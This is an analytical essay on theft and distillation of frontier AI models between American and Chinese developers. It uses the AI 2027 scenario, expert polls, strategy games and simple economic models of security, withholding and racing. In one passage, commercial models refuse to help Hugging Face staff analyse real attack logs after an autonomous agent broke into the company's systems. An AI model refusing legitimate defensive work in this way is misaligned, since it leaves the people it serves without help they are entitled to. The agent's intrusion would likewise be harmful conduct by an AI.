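An AI safety researcher who commented on the scenario before its release thinks China would probably have stolen Agent-3 or Agent-4 as well, mainly because of file size. Limits on outgoing data work well against a 10-terabyte file, but developers have been moving towards smaller models that get more of their ability from reinforcement learning after the main training, and compression could shrink the file further.

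The *Security Forecast* predicts that the leading model will shrink from 10 terabytes in April 2027 to 5 in December, as better techniques make large models less necessary. If 10 terabytes take three months to copy, 5 terabytes would take about six weeks, or about 11 days if compressed to a quarter of that size. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at 1.6 terabytes, would take about two weeks without further compression.

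A thief might not need the whole model either. If most of Agent-3's advantage came from its later training, DeepCent could try to distil that part into its own model and would have less to steal. The researcher is more confident that China would get the results of this training than the full weights. But nobody knows how much of future models' value will come from each of the two stages of training, and *AI 2027* seems to assume very large models in which the first stage still matters a great deal.

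The researcher also points out that only three main models appear before OpenBrain's security becomes very strong in December. These are presumably Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4. A second theft would give DeepCent two of the three, which is close to continuous copying.

There are few models partly because so little time passes. The ten months after the theft leave room for only three consecutive three-month operations. The same researcher accepts that this limits the number of thefts and thinks a single theft remains plausible, though less likely.

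If AI progressed more slowly, thieves would have more time. *AI 2027* says the progress it places in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. If that progress took five years instead of one, there would be time for 20 three-month operations instead of four. A four-month-old copy would also be less outdated, because the leader would have advanced less in the meantime.

### What a second theft would gain

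The gain from a second theft depends on how quickly the file gets out. Suppose DeepCent puts a second stolen model to use in December 2027, after one month of work to get it running. The growth rates in the *Security Forecast* then give these results:

| Time to copy the file out | Turnaround time | DeepCent's lag in December | OpenBrain's speedup compared with DeepCent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second theft | – | 1.7 months | 5 times |
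| 3 months | 4 months | 1.7 months | 5 times |
| 6 weeks | 2.5 months | 1.7 months | 5 times |
| 2 weeks | 1.5 months | 1.5 months | 4 times |
| 2 days | 1.1 months | 1.1 months | 2.7 times |

A second theft helps DeepCent only if the copying takes less than about three weeks. If it takes two days, the theft shortens DeepCent's lag by less than three weeks, but OpenBrain is advancing so quickly that this nearly halves its advantage in research speed. A disagreement about compression can therefore matter more than one about whether the theft succeeds.

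The chance of success still matters. Two main models are left after Agent-2. If DeepCent tries to steal each one once, and each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one more theft is 19 percent. At 30 percent per attempt it is 51 percent, and at 50 percent it is 75 percent. Two forecasters could therefore disagree about whether a second theft is likely even if their estimates for each attempt were fairly close.

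DeepCent would also have more to steal if other American companies were near the frontier. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, another scenario in which DeepCent steals Agent-2, OpenBrain is only about a month ahead of its competitors in AI research. If OpenBrain then improved its security, DeepCent could try to steal a competitor's model instead. If it succeeded, it would be about a month further behind than if it had copied OpenBrain's. The two scenarios come from the same forecasters, so they are not independent evidence that such a theft will happen.

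### What security specialists expect

The *Security Forecast* uses two anonymous polls of people at AI security workshops, one in Berkeley in November 2024 with 27 respondents and one online in January 2025 with about ten. The first three results in the table are shares of respondents, and the others are the group's probability estimates.

| Statement | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal a leading American model's weights before 2030 | 27 | 78% agreed, 7% disagreed |
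| No company will reach level 5 without legal pressure and government help | 27 | 63% agreed, 19% disagreed |
| With top government priority, reaching level 5 would take under six months | 27 | 22% agreed, 56% disagreed |
| If a state steals weights in 2027, the US government will find out within a month | About 10 | 47% |
| If it finds out that China stole a model with a perfect score on a set of hacking problems, it will urgently raise security to level 5 within six months | About 10 | 33% |
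| At least one of 200 top researchers in a US government project will be a spy or under coercion | About 10 | 51% |

Most respondents expected a theft, but neither poll covered how many there would be. The 47 percent estimate weakens the assumption that there will be only one. In *AI 2027*, the United States discovers the theft immediately and can make another one harder. The specialists thought it slightly more likely than not that a theft would go unnoticed for at least a month, which would leave the thief with access and time to take a newer version.

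The forecast raises the 47 percent on the assumption that the government will be paying closer attention by 2027. It also has OpenBrain reach level 5 by the end of that year, although the specialists gave a large American data centre only a 42 percent chance of meeting that standard before 2028. These adjustments may be reasonable, but they make a second theft less likely than the poll results would.

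Polls like these can show what informed people worry about, and some respondents may know things about attackers that are not public. They can't provide a success rate for theft, because nobody has a record of correct predictions about stolen weights. The groups were also so small that three people changing their minds would have moved a result in the larger poll by 11 percentage points. People who attend a workshop on AI security probably also take the threat more seriously than other security specialists do.

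AI 2027 concludes that no American AI project is on track to be secure by 2027 against theft by a state, yet its story includes only one theft. These are easier to reconcile if the government steps in after the theft, as it does in the story. Without such a change, the weaknesses that allowed the first theft would remain.

### Theft in strategy games

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. Teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and leading technology companies. They choose research projects and political actions, some in secret, and a facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

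Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events in the game. In the late stages, one bloc often led in AI research while the other was better at hacking, so the bloc that was behind in research could steal AI it had not managed to build itself. Thefts sometimes succeeded even when companies and governments combined their defences. Teams that had led for most of the game could discover near the end that a rival had stolen their work.

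A theft in the final turn could change the race immediately, and more than one team often reached the most advanced level of AI in that turn. But a turn represents about two years, so the game can't distinguish a lag of two months from one of six. The effect of a theft in the final turn also has no time to fade. If real AI development had a similar end point, where the first to reach it gained a permanent advantage, a single theft just before it could matter as much as years of copying.

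The frequency of theft in the game is not an estimate of its frequency in the real world. The designers gave each team a "cyber power" score and a way to act in secret, so hacking was an obvious move. The players came mostly from groups already interested in AI and its risks, and they faced no real legal penalty if they were caught. Gruetzemacher and colleagues based their findings on the recollections of three facilitators, who helped design the game and co-wrote the paper. The facilitators filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 games.

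In the strategy games, players with different goals kept choosing theft, which suggests that it appeals to a team that is behind and expects the winner to gain a great deal. The games can also reveal possibilities that a written scenario leaves out, such as an alliance that is ahead in hacking but behind in research. The dice rolls are not evidence of how likely a real attack is to succeed.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses a scenario with one theft to examine how the US government would respond. An American developer plans to stop work on a dangerous model for at least a few months, and a foreign power steals the weights, probably with an insider's help. A second theft would add little, because the developer isn't making anything newer.

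### How 2026 compares with the scenario

*AI 2027* places the theft in February 2027, so events in 2026 are evidence only about its predictions for the months before. Its forecast that China would lag by six months in mid-2026 was good, falling roughly midway between CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Epoch AI's for Kimi K3.

The forecast of how much AI would speed up research was also close. The *Security Forecast* has AI doubling the leader's research speed by December 2026, and METR's estimate for Anthropic in November was a factor of about 1.9, though the two may not measure the same thing. The forecasters are much less confident about the years after 2026. Their forecasts up to then mostly extend existing trends, while their forecasts for 2027 depend on how strongly AI accelerates its own development.

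The scenario looks less accurate about how China's AI companies work together. In *AI 2027*, China starts bringing them together in mid-2026, and by the end of the year they share model weights and divide up work. In reality, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba were still developing separate models. Separate companies might each need a copy of a stolen model, or the government might have to choose which of them received it.

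*AI 2027* also says little about distillation, the form of copying that American developers reported most often in 2026. Anthropic says the Chinese companies are close to the frontier because of their talent, gaps in export controls and large-scale distillation, and doesn't mention stolen weights. In the scenario, DeepCent has to train its own models after losing its last spy, but OpenBrain has just released Agent-3-mini, a smaller version of Agent-3, to the public. DeepCent could distil it but would probably gain little, because Agent-3 is four months old by then and DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain's newest private model.

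## What a leader does when it knows it is being copied

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain responds to the theft by tightening its security and continuing to race. It could also have slowed down, kept its models to itself for longer, published its research or tried to negotiate. The best choice depends partly on whether the leader has lost one model or expects to lose every model.

If a rival copies every model and takes two months each time, it stays two months behind however fast the leader moves. Moving faster therefore widens the capability gap but not the leader's lead in time. The rival also gets each advance without paying for the research.

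### What copying does to the reward for research

Suppose a model earns its developer 100 a month until a rival copies it, which takes the rival two months, and 40 a month after that. The developer can release a new model every six months or every three, and customers pay the same for every generation. These numbers are invented. The table shows the developer's profit per month.

| Cost of each model | Does the rival copy? | New model every six months | New model every three months |
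|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 83 | 67 |
| 100 | Yes | 43 | 47 |
| 400 | No | 33 | −33 |
| 400 | Yes | −7 | −53 |

If models are cheap to develop, copying makes the developer work faster. It has the best model to itself for two months after each release, so releasing a model every three months instead of every six doubles its total time ahead, and the extra income covers the extra cost. If models are expensive, copying makes development unprofitable at either pace, and the developer stops.

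Economists have described both effects. Kenneth Arrow, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), argued that companies invest too little in research because others can use the results without paying. Philippe Aghion, Christopher Harris and colleagues, in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (2001), modelled industries in which a laggard has to catch up with the leader before it can overtake. In their model, a little imitation almost always speeds up growth because companies that are level with each other innovate hard to get ahead, but too much imitation slows growth.

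Nobody has worked out how much copying of AI models would be too much. The loss to the leader may be small if its customers don't switch to the copy. Anthropic notes that businesses have adopted open Chinese models less than closed frontier ones. A government would also have to take into account what the rival's army or intelligence services do with a copy, which isn't reflected in a company's revenue.

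### Slowing down

The best argument for slowing down is that a leader whose rival copies everything controls how fast both advance. If the leader halves its speed, the rival stays two months behind because there is half as much to copy. The capability gap shrinks from two months of progress at the old pace to one month, but the leader gets twice as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

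*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes the converse point about time. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of thinking.) If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have only half as long to use each generation of models for safety work, so they make less progress before a more dangerous model arrives.

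However, the leader can safely slow down only to the pace of the rival's own research. If the rival could manage half the leader's old pace without copying, a leader that slowed to a third of that old pace would lose its lead. A leader that halves its speed while a domestic competitor continues at full speed will also soon fall behind that competitor, and the rival can copy the competitor instead.

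### Racing on a short lead

A two-month lead might still be worth having if something decisive happens in that time. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that even a few months' lead in superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could bring a decisive military advantage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be enough for a country to dominate its rivals. They suggest that its AI might have to be at, say, level 30 while theirs was at level 15. If rivals were two months behind, the leader would have to advance seven and a half levels a month to be that far ahead. At one level a month, it would be only two levels ahead. The argument for racing therefore works only if a small difference has a very powerful effect or progress is extremely fast. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that such fast progress also makes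 the leader more likely to lose control of its own AI.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one or two years would let the leader spend an extra six months on safety at the critical point, while a lead of one or two months would leave no room for caution. He does not recommend relying on a short lead, and he expects the leader to need better security as well as speed.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic, because a country's own behaviour affects what its rivals do. In 2025 they saw little sign of a true race, since governments were investing little in frontier systems and researchers still moved between countries. Copying makes it harder to tell whether a rival has decided to race, because a rival that copies every model can stay near the frontier without a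 large project of its own.

### Keeping models internal

Holding a model back prevents others from distilling it but doesn't stop a thief inside the network from stealing it. The leader also gives up the income from selling the model, and people who would have used it for harmless or protective purposes have to wait.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this last drawback. Well-resourced adversaries and ordinary defenders, such as software maintainers, each look for a substitute for the withheld model. They could steal it, distil it, develop their own or use another company's. In the model, each group finds a substitute at a constant average rate per year, λ. If the adversaries' rate is higher, withholding the model gives them more time with the capability than the defenders get.

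Releasing the model helps a group only to the extent that it would otherwise have had no substitute. If the model is worth *q* to a group, then *t* years after release the expected gain is

gain from release = *q* × *e*^(−λ*t*)

In Commey's illustrative case, adversaries need 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for the model, and defenders need 1.43. Releasing the model after one year therefore gives adversaries 39 percent of its value to them and defenders 50 percent. A rival that needs two months on average would gain only 0.2 percent, because it would almost certainly have a copy by then anyway.

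This doesn't mean that the leader should release everything. Minor criminals who can't steal or distil a model gain nearly its full value when anyone can download it, and the developer can't take it back. Commey's model includes both costs. It also includes a compromise in which selected defenders get the model early and the public gets it later. The early period helps only if the defenders have their protection in place before an adversary finds a substitute and before the public release. If μ is the rate at which defenders finish and τ the length of the early period in years, the chance of this is

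μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − *e*^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The next table uses Commey's assumption that defenders need a little under five months on average.

| Early access for defenders | Adversary needs about a year | Adversary needs about two months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 42% | 26% |
| 12 months | 70% | 29% |

A longer early period helps a lot against a slow rival, but nine more months add only three percentage points against one that copies quickly. In that case, the leader would do better to help defenders work faster.

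Commey compared the policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Permanently controlled access was the best choice in 18 percent of them. With narrower ranges for the assumptions, the share was 8 percent, and with wider ranges, 32 percent. None of the inputs are measurements, so a developer can't use these shares to choose a policy. But the comparison does show that the best choice depends heavily on how fast each group can find a substitute, how much damage casual misuse would do, and the benefits of wider access.

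Restrictions can hinder defenders, as happened in July 2026 after an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of the model-sharing website Hugging Face. When the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models refused because the logs contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open model that they ran themselves.

A developer's own interests may also differ from the public's. Commey notes that controlled access protects subscription income whether or not it delays any adversary. A developer might therefore cite security as its reason for keeping a model closed when the main benefit is commercial. A company could also release a model to weaken a competitor and leave others to suffer the harm from misuse.

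### When security is worth its cost

Security costs money and slows research, because staff have to ask for access, work in separate groups and use fewer outside tools. A simple calculation shows how much of this a leader should accept. Suppose security slows the leader by a share *s* and stops the copying completely, and the rival's own research then runs at a share *r* of the leader's old pace. Each month the leader gains 1 − *s* months of progress at the old pace and the rival gains *r*. If the gap is *d* when the last stolen model goes into use, then *H* months later it is

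gap = *d* + (1 − *s* − *r*)*H*

Without security, the lead would have stayed at *d*, so security widens the lead whenever *s* is less than 1 − *r*. The table gives the lead after a year for *d* = 2.

| Slowdown from security | Rival's own pace 0.13 | Rival's own pace 0.5 | Rival's own pace 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 11.2 months | 6.8 months | 2 months |
| 30 percent | 8.8 months | 4.4 months | −0.4 months |
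| 50 percent | 6.4 months | 2 months | −2.8 months |

A negative number means the rival has overtaken the leader. If the rival depends on copying, even very burdensome security is worthwhile. If the rival is nearly as good at research as the leader, security that slows the leader by more than a tenth does more harm than good.

Aschenbrenner makes the same argument in words: American laboratories would do better to work at 90 percent of their speed and keep a lead than to work at full speed and have rivals take everything. The 10 percent slowdown is his example. Nobody has measured the real figure, which could be lower for some security measures. He notes that some trading firms keep and profit from secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

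A leader can also lose almost nothing by keeping its work secret. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish his measurements of graphite, a material for building nuclear reactors. A German physicist then measured graphite incorrectly, had no published result to check against, and concluded that it wouldn't work. Aschenbrenner thinks this mistake doomed the German bomb project.

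The strongest measures would slow research much more. Aschenbrenner expects that stopping the most capable states would require cutting data centres off from outside networks, guarding them like military bases, and having researchers work in secure rooms under constant monitoring. These protections would have to cover the chips that run the models as well as those that train them. He cites an unnamed security specialist who thought China could probably still steal the weights from a private company that did everything it could, and that only something like a government project would reduce the chance of theft below 10 percent.

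The formula also assumes that the rival's pace stays the same after it loses access. In Gan's model, a rival learns more from public sources as it falls behind, so the gap levels off. With the numbers from the constant-speed version and a 10 percent slowdown, the gap would rise from two months of progress to about 5.3 months and stay there. Security would still be worthwhile for any slowdown below 53 percent, but the lead wouldn't keep growing.

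Security may also slow copying without stopping it. If it lengthens the time copying takes from two months to five, the capability gap grows unless the leader slows by more than 60 percent. If it adds only two weeks, the gap shrinks if the leader slows by more than 20 percent.

Other competitors are a more serious omission. A company that gives up 10 percent of its speed loses 1.2 months a year to a domestic competitor that takes no precautions. If it began one month ahead, it would lose first place in ten months. Meanwhile, the rival could steal from the competitor and again be two months behind the best model. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons, because each company gains by skipping precautions even though the country would be better off if they all took them. A rule that applied to every leading developer would solve this, but no single company can impose one.

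The leader might also wrongly believe that it has stopped the copying. With a 10 percent slowdown and a rival pace of 0.5, after a year it would think it was 6.8 months ahead when the real gap was 1.8 months. If it then paused for six months to work on safety, the rival would catch up after two months and move ahead during the other four.

That mistake is plausible because nobody can prove that a laboratory has no spies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory. The investor Marc Andreessen says he assumes that China downloads all their research and code every night. These are opinions, but a leader planning a long pause would want good evidence that they were wrong.

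### What successful security might provoke

Security can also make a conflict more likely. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine proposals for a secret American project to build superintelligence before China does. They accept, for the sake of argument, that whoever builds it first could overpower every other country, including by making nuclear weapons useless as a deterrent. If spies can get into the project, China keeps pace and the project achieves little. If security keeps them out, China faces a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before the project is finished.

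A rival that copies every model has less reason to attack, since it will have the same technology two months later. If the leader stopped the copying, the rival would have more reason to attack. Moving all the work into a few well-guarded sites would also give an attacker fewer targets to destroy. Katzke and Futerman add that harsh security could deter the best researchers, which would raise *s* in the formula.

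The argument depends on its assumption about military power. If superintelligence brought large but gradual advantages, a rival that lost access could respond with more research or its own weapons, which would be much better for it than war with a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that gradual progress would probably not give any country a decisive advantage. The danger also depends on timing. A company that improves its security years before superintelligence is in sight is unlikely to provoke a war.

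### Publishing the research, or agreeing on limits

A leader that can't keep its research secret might consider trading it for something. In *Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project recommends, the United States and China regulate frontier AI together and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says America makes the offer because its analysts insist that if it slowed down alone, China would carry on and gain a dangerous advantage.

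Under Plan A, anyone can see nearly everything that AI researchers can see, including training code and model designs, and can run the same experiments. Situational Awareness instead recommends keeping this kind of knowledge strictly secret. Plan A still needs security, however, because it protects the model weights, even from the researchers.

How much a leader loses by publishing its insights depends on how much its rival already steals. In the earlier invented example, the leader finds ten insights a month, while the rival finds two and steals five. If both published everything, each would have twelve. The leader would have 20 percent more insights to work with but would lose its lead of three a month. If the rival were already stealing eight of the ten, the two would be level before publishing, and each would gain two. A leader whose rival steals nearly everything therefore loses little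 to that rival by publishing, but countries and companies without spies would gain much more.

Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter by a METR employee, says the main benefit of this openness would be oversight. When METR assessed the risks at leading AI companies, it had to decide in advance which questions to ask, and the companies could remove anything from the published answers. If everyone could see the research, outside scientists could look for problems nobody had thought to ask about, and competitors would notice when a company broke the rules. But the plan would destroy much of the companies' intellectual property and a large part of America's lead. The newsletter therefore expects a more limited system, in which independent auditors, but not the public, see the research.

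Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends that companies share information about how far they have automated their research, which would reveal much less than Plan A. It points out that in 2022 Google was still publishing detailed findings on how performance grows with scale.

Countries could also agree to stop producing what a rival would want to steal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. It would need extensive verification because the two sides don't trust each other.

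Whether such an agreement could hold depends on what each side expects to gain by breaking it. Katzke and Futerman value mutual restraint at 10 for each side and a mutual race at 1. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each side then does better by showing restraint if it thinks the other is more than 11 percent likely to do the same. They call this a trust dilemma, because both sides want to cooperate but each would race if it expected the other to.

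Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same kind of game step by step. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. They then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, partly because a rival could steal the results, and raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation would reduce the risks. With their final numbers, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the other side will also show restraint is above one third. Both sets of numbers are illustrative, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to rely only on their order.

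Copying reduces what the leader can gain by racing. It also makes inspections less risky for the leader, because inspectors can't reveal secrets the rival already has. But a rival that gets most of its progress from the leader may not want the leader to stop. It might prefer an agreement that barely restrains its own weak programme and lets the copying continue.

Anthropic disagrees with Katzke and Futerman about when to negotiate. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety but expects them to go best when America has a large lead, because it would then have more influence. Katzke and Futerman fear that trying to gain such a lead would cause the race or a war. If China can copy every model, America can't gain a large lead before negotiating unless it first stops the copying.

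### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

Leading developers have mostly tried to make copying harder. OpenAI has always hidden the full reasoning of its reasoning models from users, citing competitive advantage among its reasons, so a rival can train on the answers but not on all the steps that led to them. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies that are more than half owned by firms in countries such as China, partly because they could distil its models. It later blocked accounts and added the safeguards it announced in October 2026.

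Anthropic has also asked Congress to state clearly that distilling a model without permission is illegal. It wants companies to be free to share information about those who do it, and it wants tighter controls on chips, which distillers also need. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill.

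These steps suggest that Anthropic would rather respond to copying by protecting its lead than by slowing down. Anthropic argues in its essay that close competition would push companies to release models sooner and with fewer safety checks. That is a reason to want a longer lead, but one would also expect this position from a company that sells access to its models and has Chinese competitors.

Other restrictions mainly address other dangers, though they also hinder copiers. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because the model was so good at finding weaknesses in software. This was similar to Commey's early period for defenders. According to Anthropic, the makers of the Firefox browser used the model to fix almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as they had in an average month of 2025. The restriction also kept distillers away from the model.

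Some calls to slow down have had causes other than copying. In July 2026, according to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare ways of pacing automated AI research through international coordination. They worried that AI would soon do all the work of building its successors. Copying matters to their proposal mainly because a country that slowed down alone would want to know how fast its rivals could continue without it.

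In 2025, however, OpenAI published the weights of two gpt-oss models for anyone to download. The larger one can run on a single 80 GB chip. OpenAI kept its most capable models closed.

Followers may restrict their models too. In July 2026 China's Commerce Ministry discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS (2026), an American think tank. One option was to forbid the public release of these models. If China did so, American developers would find it harder to tell how far behind their rivals were.
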